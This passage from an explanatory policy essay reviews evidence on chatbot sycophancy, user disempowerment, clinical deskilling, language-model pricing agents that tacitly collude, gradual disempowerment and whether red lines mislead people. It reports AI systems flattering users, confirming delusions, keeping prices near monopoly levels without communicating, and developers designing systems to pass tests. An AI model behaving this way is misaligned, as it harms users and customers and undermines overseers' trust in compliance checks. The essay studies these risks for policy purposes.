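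Another result is in some tension with the earlier work on conflicts. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. This is not a failed replication, because the two teams asked different questions and used different comparisons. But it suggests that the size of the effect depends on what researchers compare flattery with.

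### An experiment that found the opposite

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) criticized earlier studies for covering only a few subjects and for measuring attitudes instead of choices. They also criticized many of these studies for not comparing an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot.

In one experiment, 1,500 people each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to make the decision alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

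The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it moved people away from their leanings, and participants who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias.

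The more sycophantic chatbot still brought people together less than the ordinary one did, though it left them no further apart than deciding alone. The comparison with deciding alone helps a regulator judge whether people are better off with chatbots, but a regulator considering whether to restrict sycophancy should compare the two chatbots, because the restriction would replace one with the other. A system can improve people's decisions overall and still leave them worse off than an equally informative system that flatters them less.

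These tasks are not much like a quarrel with a partner, and the experiment did not follow people over months of chatbot use. However, participants who already used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did, so the results do not support the idea that frequent use makes people more vulnerable.

The findings also conflict on what users want, which matters because demand for flattery would give companies a reason to supply more of it. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The difference may come from the topic, since people might want sympathy about a relationship but good information about an investment. It may also come from the degree of sycophancy, because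 the ordinary chatbot was already agreeable.

### Loneliness and heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomized trial by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 981 people sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or on any topic the user liked.

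Conversations about personal topics slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence on the chatbot. A rule that steered chatbots away from personal topics might therefore make users slightly less lonely but more dependent.

The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot. Heavy use may cause loneliness, lonely people may seek out chatbots, or something else, such as losing a job, may lead to both. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the team's preregistered research questions. These questions all compare one way of using a chatbot with another, so they do not address whether the participants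 would have been less lonely without one.

Another correlational study, *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024), did not find the same direct link between amount of use and loneliness. It surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. Neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use, which resembles addiction, were among the factors that did predict loneliness. A survey of existing users cannot show whether the chatbots made them lonely, but the null result is a reason to interpret the finding about heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial with caution.

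### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can establish causes, but most put people in artificial situations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used AI models to screen and rate the conversations so that people did not have to read them.

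The researchers looked for "situational disempowerment", in which someone's beliefs become inaccurate, or their value judgments or actions stop reflecting their own values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to form accurate beliefs or to judge and act by their own values. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. The researchers mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment, because they could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values or what happened afterwards.

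About one in 1,300 conversations with Claude (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, as when Claude confirmed a delusion. Sharma and colleagues calculated that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this. The rate may be different for other chatbots, which behave differently and attract different users.

They also searched for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may not return to tell the chatbot. Most of those with distorted beliefs continued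 to hold them, so they had no reason to complain.

A red line could cover some of this behavior. A developer can test whether a chatbot tells a user that the government is secretly following him, and many people would find even one such reply unacceptable. Drafting messages is different because each draft is ordinary help. In some conversations, users asked Claude 50 or 100 times what to say to a romantic interest and sent its words with little or no change. The concern is that these users stopped speaking for themselves.

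Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so training on such ratings could reward the wrong behavior, much as OpenAI suspected had happened with GPT-4o. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, the researchers found that the potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether this was because the models had changed, different people had started leaving ratings, or users had become more willing to reveal their troubles.

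None of this shows how much harm Claude caused, because there was no comparison group, and a person already convinced of a conspiracy may act on it with or without a chatbot. The ratings were also imprecise. The AI rater came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error could mean rating a moderate case as severe.

### Do doctors lose skills?

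People's skills can also decline without any AI system making a mistake. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, some of which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor who relies on the marks may become less attentive, even if every mark is correct.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers raised this possibility. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the study covered only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648. If AI caused the decline, about six patients in every 100 unassisted procedures left unaware of an adenoma that their doctor would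 previously have found.

The study cannot show that this was the cause, because the researchers compared two periods without assigning doctors to use AI. A change in the mix of patients, the season or some other trend might explain the difference. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors perform worse after they have used AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of five millimeters or more. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5%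 with AI and was 36.3% after. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results had changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

The null result is fairly informative about the experienced doctors. The Polish team estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31%. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a lasting 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The two teams measured different growths, but a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely in the Norwegian group. The result is less informative about the beginners, because three of the seven performed 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase.

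But both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once the software is gone. If so, doctors at a hospital that uses AI on most days could still perform worse when they occasionally have to work without it.

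Other evidence points to benefits. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that those who trained with AI later performed better. The review article *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes multiple randomized trials in which AI helped doctors find more adenomas while it was switched on. Suppose AI raised detection by six percentage points when on and lowered it by six when off. Patients as a group would still benefit if doctors used it in more than half of procedures, but patients whose doctors worked without it would be worse off.

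### How much proof should a rule require?

These studies support part of premise 2. Randomized experiments show that flattery can cause small changes in people's attitudes, and the arithmetic shows that such changes can matter at ChatGPT's scale. But nobody has measured how much of AI's total harm is gradual or diffuse. The evidence on heavy use, disempowerment and lost skills is mainly correlational, and an ordinary chatbot may do more good than harm.

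A regulator that waits for better evidence also takes a risk. At the Athens Roundtable in December 2025, participants discussed how hard it is to prove that an AI system caused a particular psychological harm, since the effects vary between people and often appear late. According to The Future Society, several argued that the industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" before acting could mean that systemic harms are never addressed. That worry is reasonable because, as in the insomnia example, a company could truthfully say that no trial had found a problem when no trial had been large enough to find one.

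But rules that need no proof can lead to arbitrary bans. Some participants at the Roundtable wanted strict bans to protect children, while others warned that broad restrictions could violate children's freedom of expression or prevent them from learning to live with AI. Regulators can't safely substitute expert opinion for data either. Before publishing their results, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict them, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further toward their initial leanings, but the effect went in the opposite direction.

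The dispute is partly about who has the burden of proof. Russell wants developers to show that their systems will not cross a red line, and a single violation would prove them wrong. With a small statistical harm, neither side can easily prove its case before release, so whoever has the burden will usually lose. Companies may go on causing unmeasured harms if the burden falls on the regulator, but if it falls on developers, they may have to withhold harmless products because they cannot rule out a rise in the rate of some harm from 1.0% to 1.1%.

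The evidence required for a rule could instead depend on how much harm the rule would do if it were mistaken. A regulator might need only modest evidence to make companies reduce flattery, since users would lose little and the decision would be easy to reverse. It should have much stronger evidence before banning teenagers from using chatbots.

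## Can AI weaken human control when no system breaks a rule?

Harm from a flattering chatbot can be traced to the one company that runs it, and a regulator with good enough data could tell that company to change the chatbot. Structural harm often has no single identifiable source, because it arises from the way many systems, companies and governments respond to one another. Researchers have closely studied a small case, in which pricing programs keep prices high without an agreement between their owners. They have also proposed a much larger and more speculative case called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them.

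### Pricing programs that stop competing

Many online sellers let software set their prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether such programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating. They built simulated markets in which each firm's prices came from a program that used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a score for every possible price in every situation, where a situation is the set of prices that the firms charged recently. After each round it updates one score:

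Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the price the program chose, π is the profit it earned, and max Q(s′, a′) is the best score available in the new situation. The learning rate α controls how quickly new experience replaces the old score, and δ, which is below 1, controls how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest score, but sometimes it tries one at random.

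The programs started with no knowledge of the market and no instruction to cooperate. They consistently settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one firm cut its price, the other's program responded with cuts for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Coordination weakened as Calvano and colleagues added firms, but was still substantial with three or four.

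A calculation shows why the high prices can last. In the basic version of the market, two firms each pay $1 to make a unit. If total sales cannot exceed 100 units a round, the first firm's sales are:

q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

The competitive price is the one at which neither firm could earn more in that round by changing its own price alone, and here it is about $1.47. The monopoly price, which maximizes the firms' combined profit, is about $1.93. The formula gives these profits per round:

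| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.93 | $1.93 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.66 | $1.93 | $41 | $20 |

At the monopoly price, customers pay almost a third more than at the competitive price and buy nearly a quarter fewer units. Either firm could earn an extra $7 in one round by undercutting the other. But if its rival then cuts its price too and both charge $1.47 for even one round, the first firm loses more than it gained. A program that has learned this from experience will keep its price high.

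The study's main weakness as a warning about real markets was that its programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, and few companies would wait that long. Language models avoid this delay because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market, with two firms and only 300 rounds. In each round the model received recent prices, its own firm's sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself in the previous round. It could not communicate with the rival firm's model, and it was not told that the rival was a computer.

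Fish and colleagues ran 42 of these markets, 21 with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets told the model to maximize long-run profit. One also told it to avoid actions that undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both sets, but they were substantially higher with the one that stressed profitability, and the firms' total profit then came close to the monopoly maximum.

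The researchers also tested why this happened. They restarted the markets from an early round after replacing one model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged substantially more than it had the first time, so concern about price wars in its notes was at least part of the cause. A newer model, GPT-5.2, also kept prices above the competitive level.

Other experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which companies run by language models divided several product markets between them without communicating. Evidence from real companies is thinner. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and others in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. But a firm can also raise its markup by learning which customers will pay more, so the study does not show that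 the programs coordinated.

### What would a red line forbid here?

No single act in these markets belongs on a list of red lines. A program raises a price by five cents, follows a rival's cut, or records that price wars are expensive, all of which shopkeepers lawfully do. Testing one system alone before release would not have exposed the problem either. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because, of the models they tried, it had set prices best when it had a market to itself.

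A regulator could instead require that two copies of a program, placed in a simulated market, do not settle on prices above the competitive level. Testers could check this in a simulation because they know the formula for demand. In a real market, nobody knows exactly what the competitive price is, and the rival's program may come from another developer. The experiment with two sets of instructions also shows that harmless-looking changes in a user's wording can raise prices. A developer would have to guarantee the program's conduct with instructions and rivals that had not been tested.

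The law could hold the companies responsible, though Calvano and colleagues point out that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements. But Daniel Glad, a US Department of Justice official quoted by Fish and colleagues, said in 2026 that a company has no serious antitrust compliance program if nobody understands how its pricing technology works. That standard applies to the company and its staff, whatever the program does in any one round.

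### Harm without misuse or accident

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) call this kind of problem structural. Analysts had mostly divided the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone intends harm, and accidents, where a system fails. The article added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it. In its summary of the article, the research organization GovAI names nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict as areas where AI could be destabilizing without fitting either category.

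For example, some countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines so that an enemy can't destroy them all in a surprise attack. If software became very good at locating submarines, each side in a crisis might fear losing its missiles and have a reason to fire first. The software would only have analyzed sonar data correctly, and its owners might have bought it purely for defense.

Useful software can also come to harm the people it serves when it is used to improve a measurement. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning will make people better at getting what they can measure, and that this could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". This was the first part of his alternative to the usual picture of catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise. A hospital, for example, might use software to shorten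 its waiting list, at first by scheduling operations more efficiently. Once the easy scheduling improvements have been made, the easiest way to shorten the list further may be to send patients letters that discourage them from having surgery. Every letter could be polite and accurate, and the hospital would look better than its neighbors.

Institutions had misleading measures long before AI, and they sometimes replace them when people notice. Christiano's argument therefore depends on software exploiting measures faster than people can fix them. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarizes this step as a claim that machine learning favors easily measured goals much more strongly than human institutions do. The essayist was unsure why anyone should find the result likely enough to worry about, but didn't claim to have a decisive objection. Hospitals can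 count cancellations and survey patients, so the outcome depends on whether someone checks the software's work against what patients want.

The first part of Christiano's account describes a slow decline, whereas in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, slow damage ends in a sudden collapse. In her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and constant surveillance has destroyed trust in government. AI-driven cyberattacks then shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust each other drift into war.

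An enforced red line against cyberattacks would remove this trigger, but a solar storm could also shut down the power grids of a weakened society. She considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt the rest. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but economies and supply chains largely recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be irreversible.

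### Why institutions serve people

If a pricing program overcharges customers, they can still defend themselves by buying elsewhere, complaining, or voting for politicians who will change the law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could weaken such defenses throughout society, even without a sudden jump in its abilities or any attempt by AI systems to seize power.

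Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, cultures and states serve human interests. People sometimes exert control deliberately, as when voters remove a government or consumers boycott a company. Institutions also serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers, who earn money and spend it on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to educate people and to avoid provoking them too far. The researchers think people underestimate how much this dependence matters because no society has existed without it. If AI replaces human labor and judgment, institutions could need people less and gradually stop providing what people want.

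The economic part of the argument starts from the United States, where wages and other payments for labor have stayed near 60% of national output for over a century and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI workers become cheaper and better than human ones, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that do not. The change could look like prosperity for a long time. In an economy with an output of 100, workers might earn 60. If output grew tenfold while labor's share fell to 10%, they would earn 100, two-thirds more than before. But everyone else, including companies run by AI, would have nine times as much income as workers and could outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of share relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford necessities.

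In culture, AI might remove the need for human believers, which has limited harmful ideas. Ideas that ruin their followers have tended to die out when the followers' community fails. AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another, so an idea might spread even if it harmed people badly. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Stories about Sydney spread online and entered the training data of later models, and users could then easily coax other companies' models into behaving like it. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because models reproduced it easily.

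Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI companies with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and often give them less say. AI could also replace police and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, so a government would have less to fear from protests. Elections might continue while AI systems wrote most laws and advised the politicians who passed them.

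Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can spread damage as easily as contain it, so people can't count on the state to protect them from the economy, or on culture to restrain the state. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one institution can also create a weakness in another. If a government supported unemployed citizens with money from AI companies, they would no longer go hungry, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

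Throughout this process, each AI system could be doing what its user asked. The Beijing line against systems that unduly increase their own power would not obviously apply, because managers and ministers would be handing over power voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues also say the process could plausibly lead to human extinction. This is the least certain step, since it requires institutions to become indifferent to people's survival as well as their opinions, and there is no close historical precedent.

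### Would people notice and resist?

One objection is that AI systems that served their users would warn them, but a warning would not change the incentive to replace people. A manager who asked an honest assistant about replacing the accounting department could learn how much money it would save and what would happen if every company did the same. A company that kept its accountants would still have higher costs than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues address the related question of whether people would notice and coordinate. They think pressures in one institution would undermine attempts to resist in another, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to preserve human control.

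However, the objection is stronger when the person warned is a voter or a minister, because a government can change the incentive for every company at once. Governments have often regulated industries in which no company could afford to stop on its own. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this, since one of their proposals is to develop AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests. Honest advice would therefore make disempowerment less likely, but how much less depends on whether governments could still act on it.

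A second reason for optimism is that people would still own the machines. Shareholders could live on profits after wages had fallen, and governments could distribute shares to everyone. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership might keep people comfortable, but doubt that it would keep them in control. They cite Millidge, who compares future owners with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison supports both sides, because the aristocrats lost influence but many remained rich for generations, and the people who displaced them were human.

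Voting rights might also survive. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a stable democracy, even though the comparison with oil states suggests that governments could stop taking voters seriously. It had democratic institutions before it found oil, and perhaps countries that enter an age of AI with strong institutions could keep them too. However, the Norwegian state still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and nobody has observed a government that needed almost nothing from its people.

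Another objection is that earlier waves of automation eventually made most people better off. Kulveit and colleagues respond that looms and calculators took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones. If AI can do nearly all mental work, displaced workers may have no better job to move into. This answer relies on a forecast of AI's abilities and assumes that people won't strongly prefer human teachers, nurses or entertainers. It also makes the theory hard to test early. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete, so rising wages would not refute the theory.

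*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh's theory and that of Kulveit and colleagues both assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because AI development needs chip factories, vast amounts of electricity and customers with money to spend, and the riots and blackouts in Kasirzadeh's scenario would threaten all three. A severe recession could also slow the replacement of workers long before people had lost control of their governments.

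### What has happened to jobs?

The argument's best data are on employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job displacement. But in occupations exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

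The 19% figure compares these young workers' employment with employment in less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed ones at about 89. If it had grown to 125, the exposed ones would be slightly above 100. The gap has been widening, however, from 16% in the November 2025 version of the paper. In that version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) also found that the relative decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting the worker, and that companies had adjusted mainly by employing fewer people, not by paying them less.

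Critics have proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which can make companies stop hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a general slump at some companies would not explain their result. Interest rates could still matter if companies short of money cut beginners in jobs exposed to AI first. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That date slightly weakens the case for AI as the cause, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, whereas the US Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March.

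Remote work might also explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. People can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and beginners learn less when they rarely sit beside experienced colleagues, so companies with remote staff may prefer to hire people who already know the work. The pattern remained when Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) excluded occupations suited to remote work, though remote work could still account for part of the gap in those occupations.

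These findings offer limited support for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues describe one mechanism in which companies and individuals stop investing in human skills once they expect AI to take over the work. A company that stops hiring junior programmers also stops training future senior ones, and it breaks no rule. But experienced workers are still in demand, and a gap in one age group is far from an economy that does not need people. A fall in labor's share of national income that continued for years as AI spread would be stronger evidence. If AI took over most tasks in several large occupations and that share stayed near 60%, the theory would look much weaker.

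### A longer list or a different target?

Structural harm is hard to prevent by adding more acts to a red-line list, because the damage done by one act depends on what others do. A shopping assistant that overcharges a customer by $5 causes a $5 loss regardless of what other assistants do, so a regulator can reduce the total loss by lowering the limit on overcharges. In the simulated market, a firm that charges $1.93 while its rival charges $1.47 sells only about 13 units and mainly hurts itself. The same price does much more damage to customers when the rival charges it too. A limit on one program's conduct cannot distinguish these two cases unless it also refers to the other program.

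The same difficulty applies to larger harms. A red line against AI drafting laws would stop a clerk from asking a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph, even though the danger arises only when legislatures rely on AI for most of their work. A red line against AI doing a human's job would forbid most useful software. Neither act is wrong in itself, and defining it more strictly would not change that.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* similarly concludes that, because no single agent or event causes gradual loss of control, much of the risk has to be managed downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met. The gap therefore comes mainly from regulating the behavior of individual systems, and only secondarily from the length of the list. More items could still help a little. Regulators could test groups of systems together,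 as in the pricing experiments, and a ban on cyberattacks would remove one of the shocks that might bring down a weakened society.

What a rule limits also matters more than its form. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI ownership of assets. A legislature could write either rule as a short, absolute prohibition, much like a red line. But these rules would limit how much authority people and institutions hand over to AI, and a developer could not show compliance by testing its model before release.

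## Do red lines create false reassurance?

Rules that limit how much authority people hand over to AI would need political support, and a list of red lines might use some of it up. Premise 3 of the objection, that people will mistake compliance for safety or that the list will displace other rules, is a causal claim. For it to be true, people would have to be less careful, or ask for less, in a world with red lines than in the same world without them. That could happen in four ways:

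- The public treats compliance as proof that a system is safe.
- A partial measure lowers support for a fuller one.
- Developers design their systems to pass the tests.
- People take more risks because they feel protected.

No published experiment appears to have tested any of these with AI red lines. The closest evidence comes from research on certification labels, climate policy, news about AI, cigarettes and seat belts.

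### Does a certificate make people trust AI more?

Red lines would mislead the public only if people heard that a system complied, trusted it more as a result, and extended that trust to risks the red lines don't cover. Several researchers have tested whether certificates raise trust.

In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues asked people to imagine applying to a company that used an AI system to decide whom to interview. Some participants also saw a label for trustworthy AI, with an explanation of what it meant. In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised trust in the system's competence by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a plain label raised it by 2.1 points, and a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.6. In the third, with 846 people, seeing a labeled system lowered trust in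 an unlabeled one.

The second experiment is the most worrying for red lines because a list of what a certificate covers made people more trusting, and nothing suggests it made them wonder what was missing. But de Almeida and colleagues didn't ask about harms outside the list. Their first two experiments also used convenience samples recruited through social media and direct messages, and the systems were fictional.

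Other evidence is weaker. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the issuing institution. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a possible explanation, that labels make more difference for moderately trustworthy systems than for those at either extreme. If the issuer matters, a certificate from a respected regulator would reassure people more than one from a developer. The regulator's certificate would deserve more trust, but people might also be more willing to believe that it covered everything.

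People's stated trust may not predict what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people saw a flattering AI system with either no label or one of three increasingly severe warnings. The two stronger warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the system and how likely they said they were to return to it, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A reassuring label might likewise change what people say about a system more than how they use it.

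Higher trust may also be justified. Suppose 30% of the expected harm from a chatbot comes from acts on a red-line list, and enforcement prevents all of them. Users would then be right to think the chatbot is 30% less dangerous, but misled if they thought it was 80% less dangerous. None of these experiments compared trust with the actual reduction in risk, so they can show that labels reassure people, but not that labels reassure them too much.

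### Does a partial measure weaken support for a fuller one?

Red lines could also displace wider rules even if nobody overestimated the red lines. That would happen only if voters saw both as answers to the same problem and found the wider rules burdensome enough to welcome an alternative.

Three behavioral scientists at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities found this pattern in climate policy in 2019. They asked people about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "nudge" that would enroll households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. In the first of six experiments, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers. When the only options were the tax or nothing, 70% chose the tax, but only 55% did when they could also choose the nudge, either alone or with the tax.

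In a later experiment with 802 people, which described the costs of the tax in more detail, the energy nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%, whereas a nudge to save for retirement left it at 44%. The energy nudge also reduced support among people with policy expertise. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in roles that influenced policy, 76% supported the tax if they considered it first, but only 59% did if they considered the energy nudge first. The effect was weaker in one experiment with 800 people, where support fell by about eight percentage points under each of two descriptions of the tax, and neither fall was statistically significant.

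The last experiment tested two possible remedies. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. But when people who considered the nudge first were also told that the nudge would make little difference to total emissions, support for the tax was 72%. Telling them instead that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes worked equally well (73%). Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge. A regulator might therefore avoid the problem by stating prominently what a red line does not cover. People in the label experiments saw only what the certificate covered.

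Whether this applies to AI depends partly on whether people see AI risk as one problem. If they see engineered pandemics and lost jobs as separate problems, as participants did carbon emissions and pensions, a red line on weapons should not reduce support for rules on employment. Politicians who promised to "make AI safe" with a single list of red lines would encourage voters to see AI risk as one problem.

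The strength of the red line matters too. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, so a demanding measure did not displace an easy one. Russell's proposal, under which a product would leave the market after one violation, is also demanding, while a voluntary list is closer to the nudge. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, and found that relatively modest voluntary environmental programs dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. The commitments that major AI companies made together in July 2023 resemble these programs more than a legal ban does.

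The climate experiments recorded hypothetical choices, and legislation depends on much more than public opinion. They also measured only immediate support, while a real list of red lines might lead to calls for stricter rules over several years, as some treaties have. The experiments are still the best evidence for premise 3, because they show a partial measure reducing support for a better one among people who could have chosen both.

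### Do warnings about catastrophe distract people?

Campaigns for red lines usually begin with warnings about catastrophe, and some critics think these warnings do damage. *Big bang, low bar* examines an argument by the editors of *Nature*, who wrote that people should "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short lead texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

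The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points.

In the second experiment, however, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses (p = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably either due to chance or a small effect that depends on the sample.

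This is strong evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which hearing about one danger makes people forget another. It is much weaker evidence about red lines, because participants read that AI might cause a catastrophe, not that the government had prevented one, and people might relax only after hearing that it had. However, Hoes and Gilardi also found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups in a statistical analysis. If voters also separate the two kinds of risk when they think about policy, crowding out is less likely.

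Institutions can also be distracted when individuals are not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, notes that the experiments leave open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A person can worry about both bioweapons and biased hiring, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings on AI must drop one subject to add another. Data on hearings, budgets and staff before and after a government adopted red lines would show whether this happens.

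### Can developers design to the test?

A developer might satisfy a red line without making its system safer. For this to happen, passing the test would have to be easier than removing the danger, and the developer would have to escape punishment when the danger reappeared in ordinary use.

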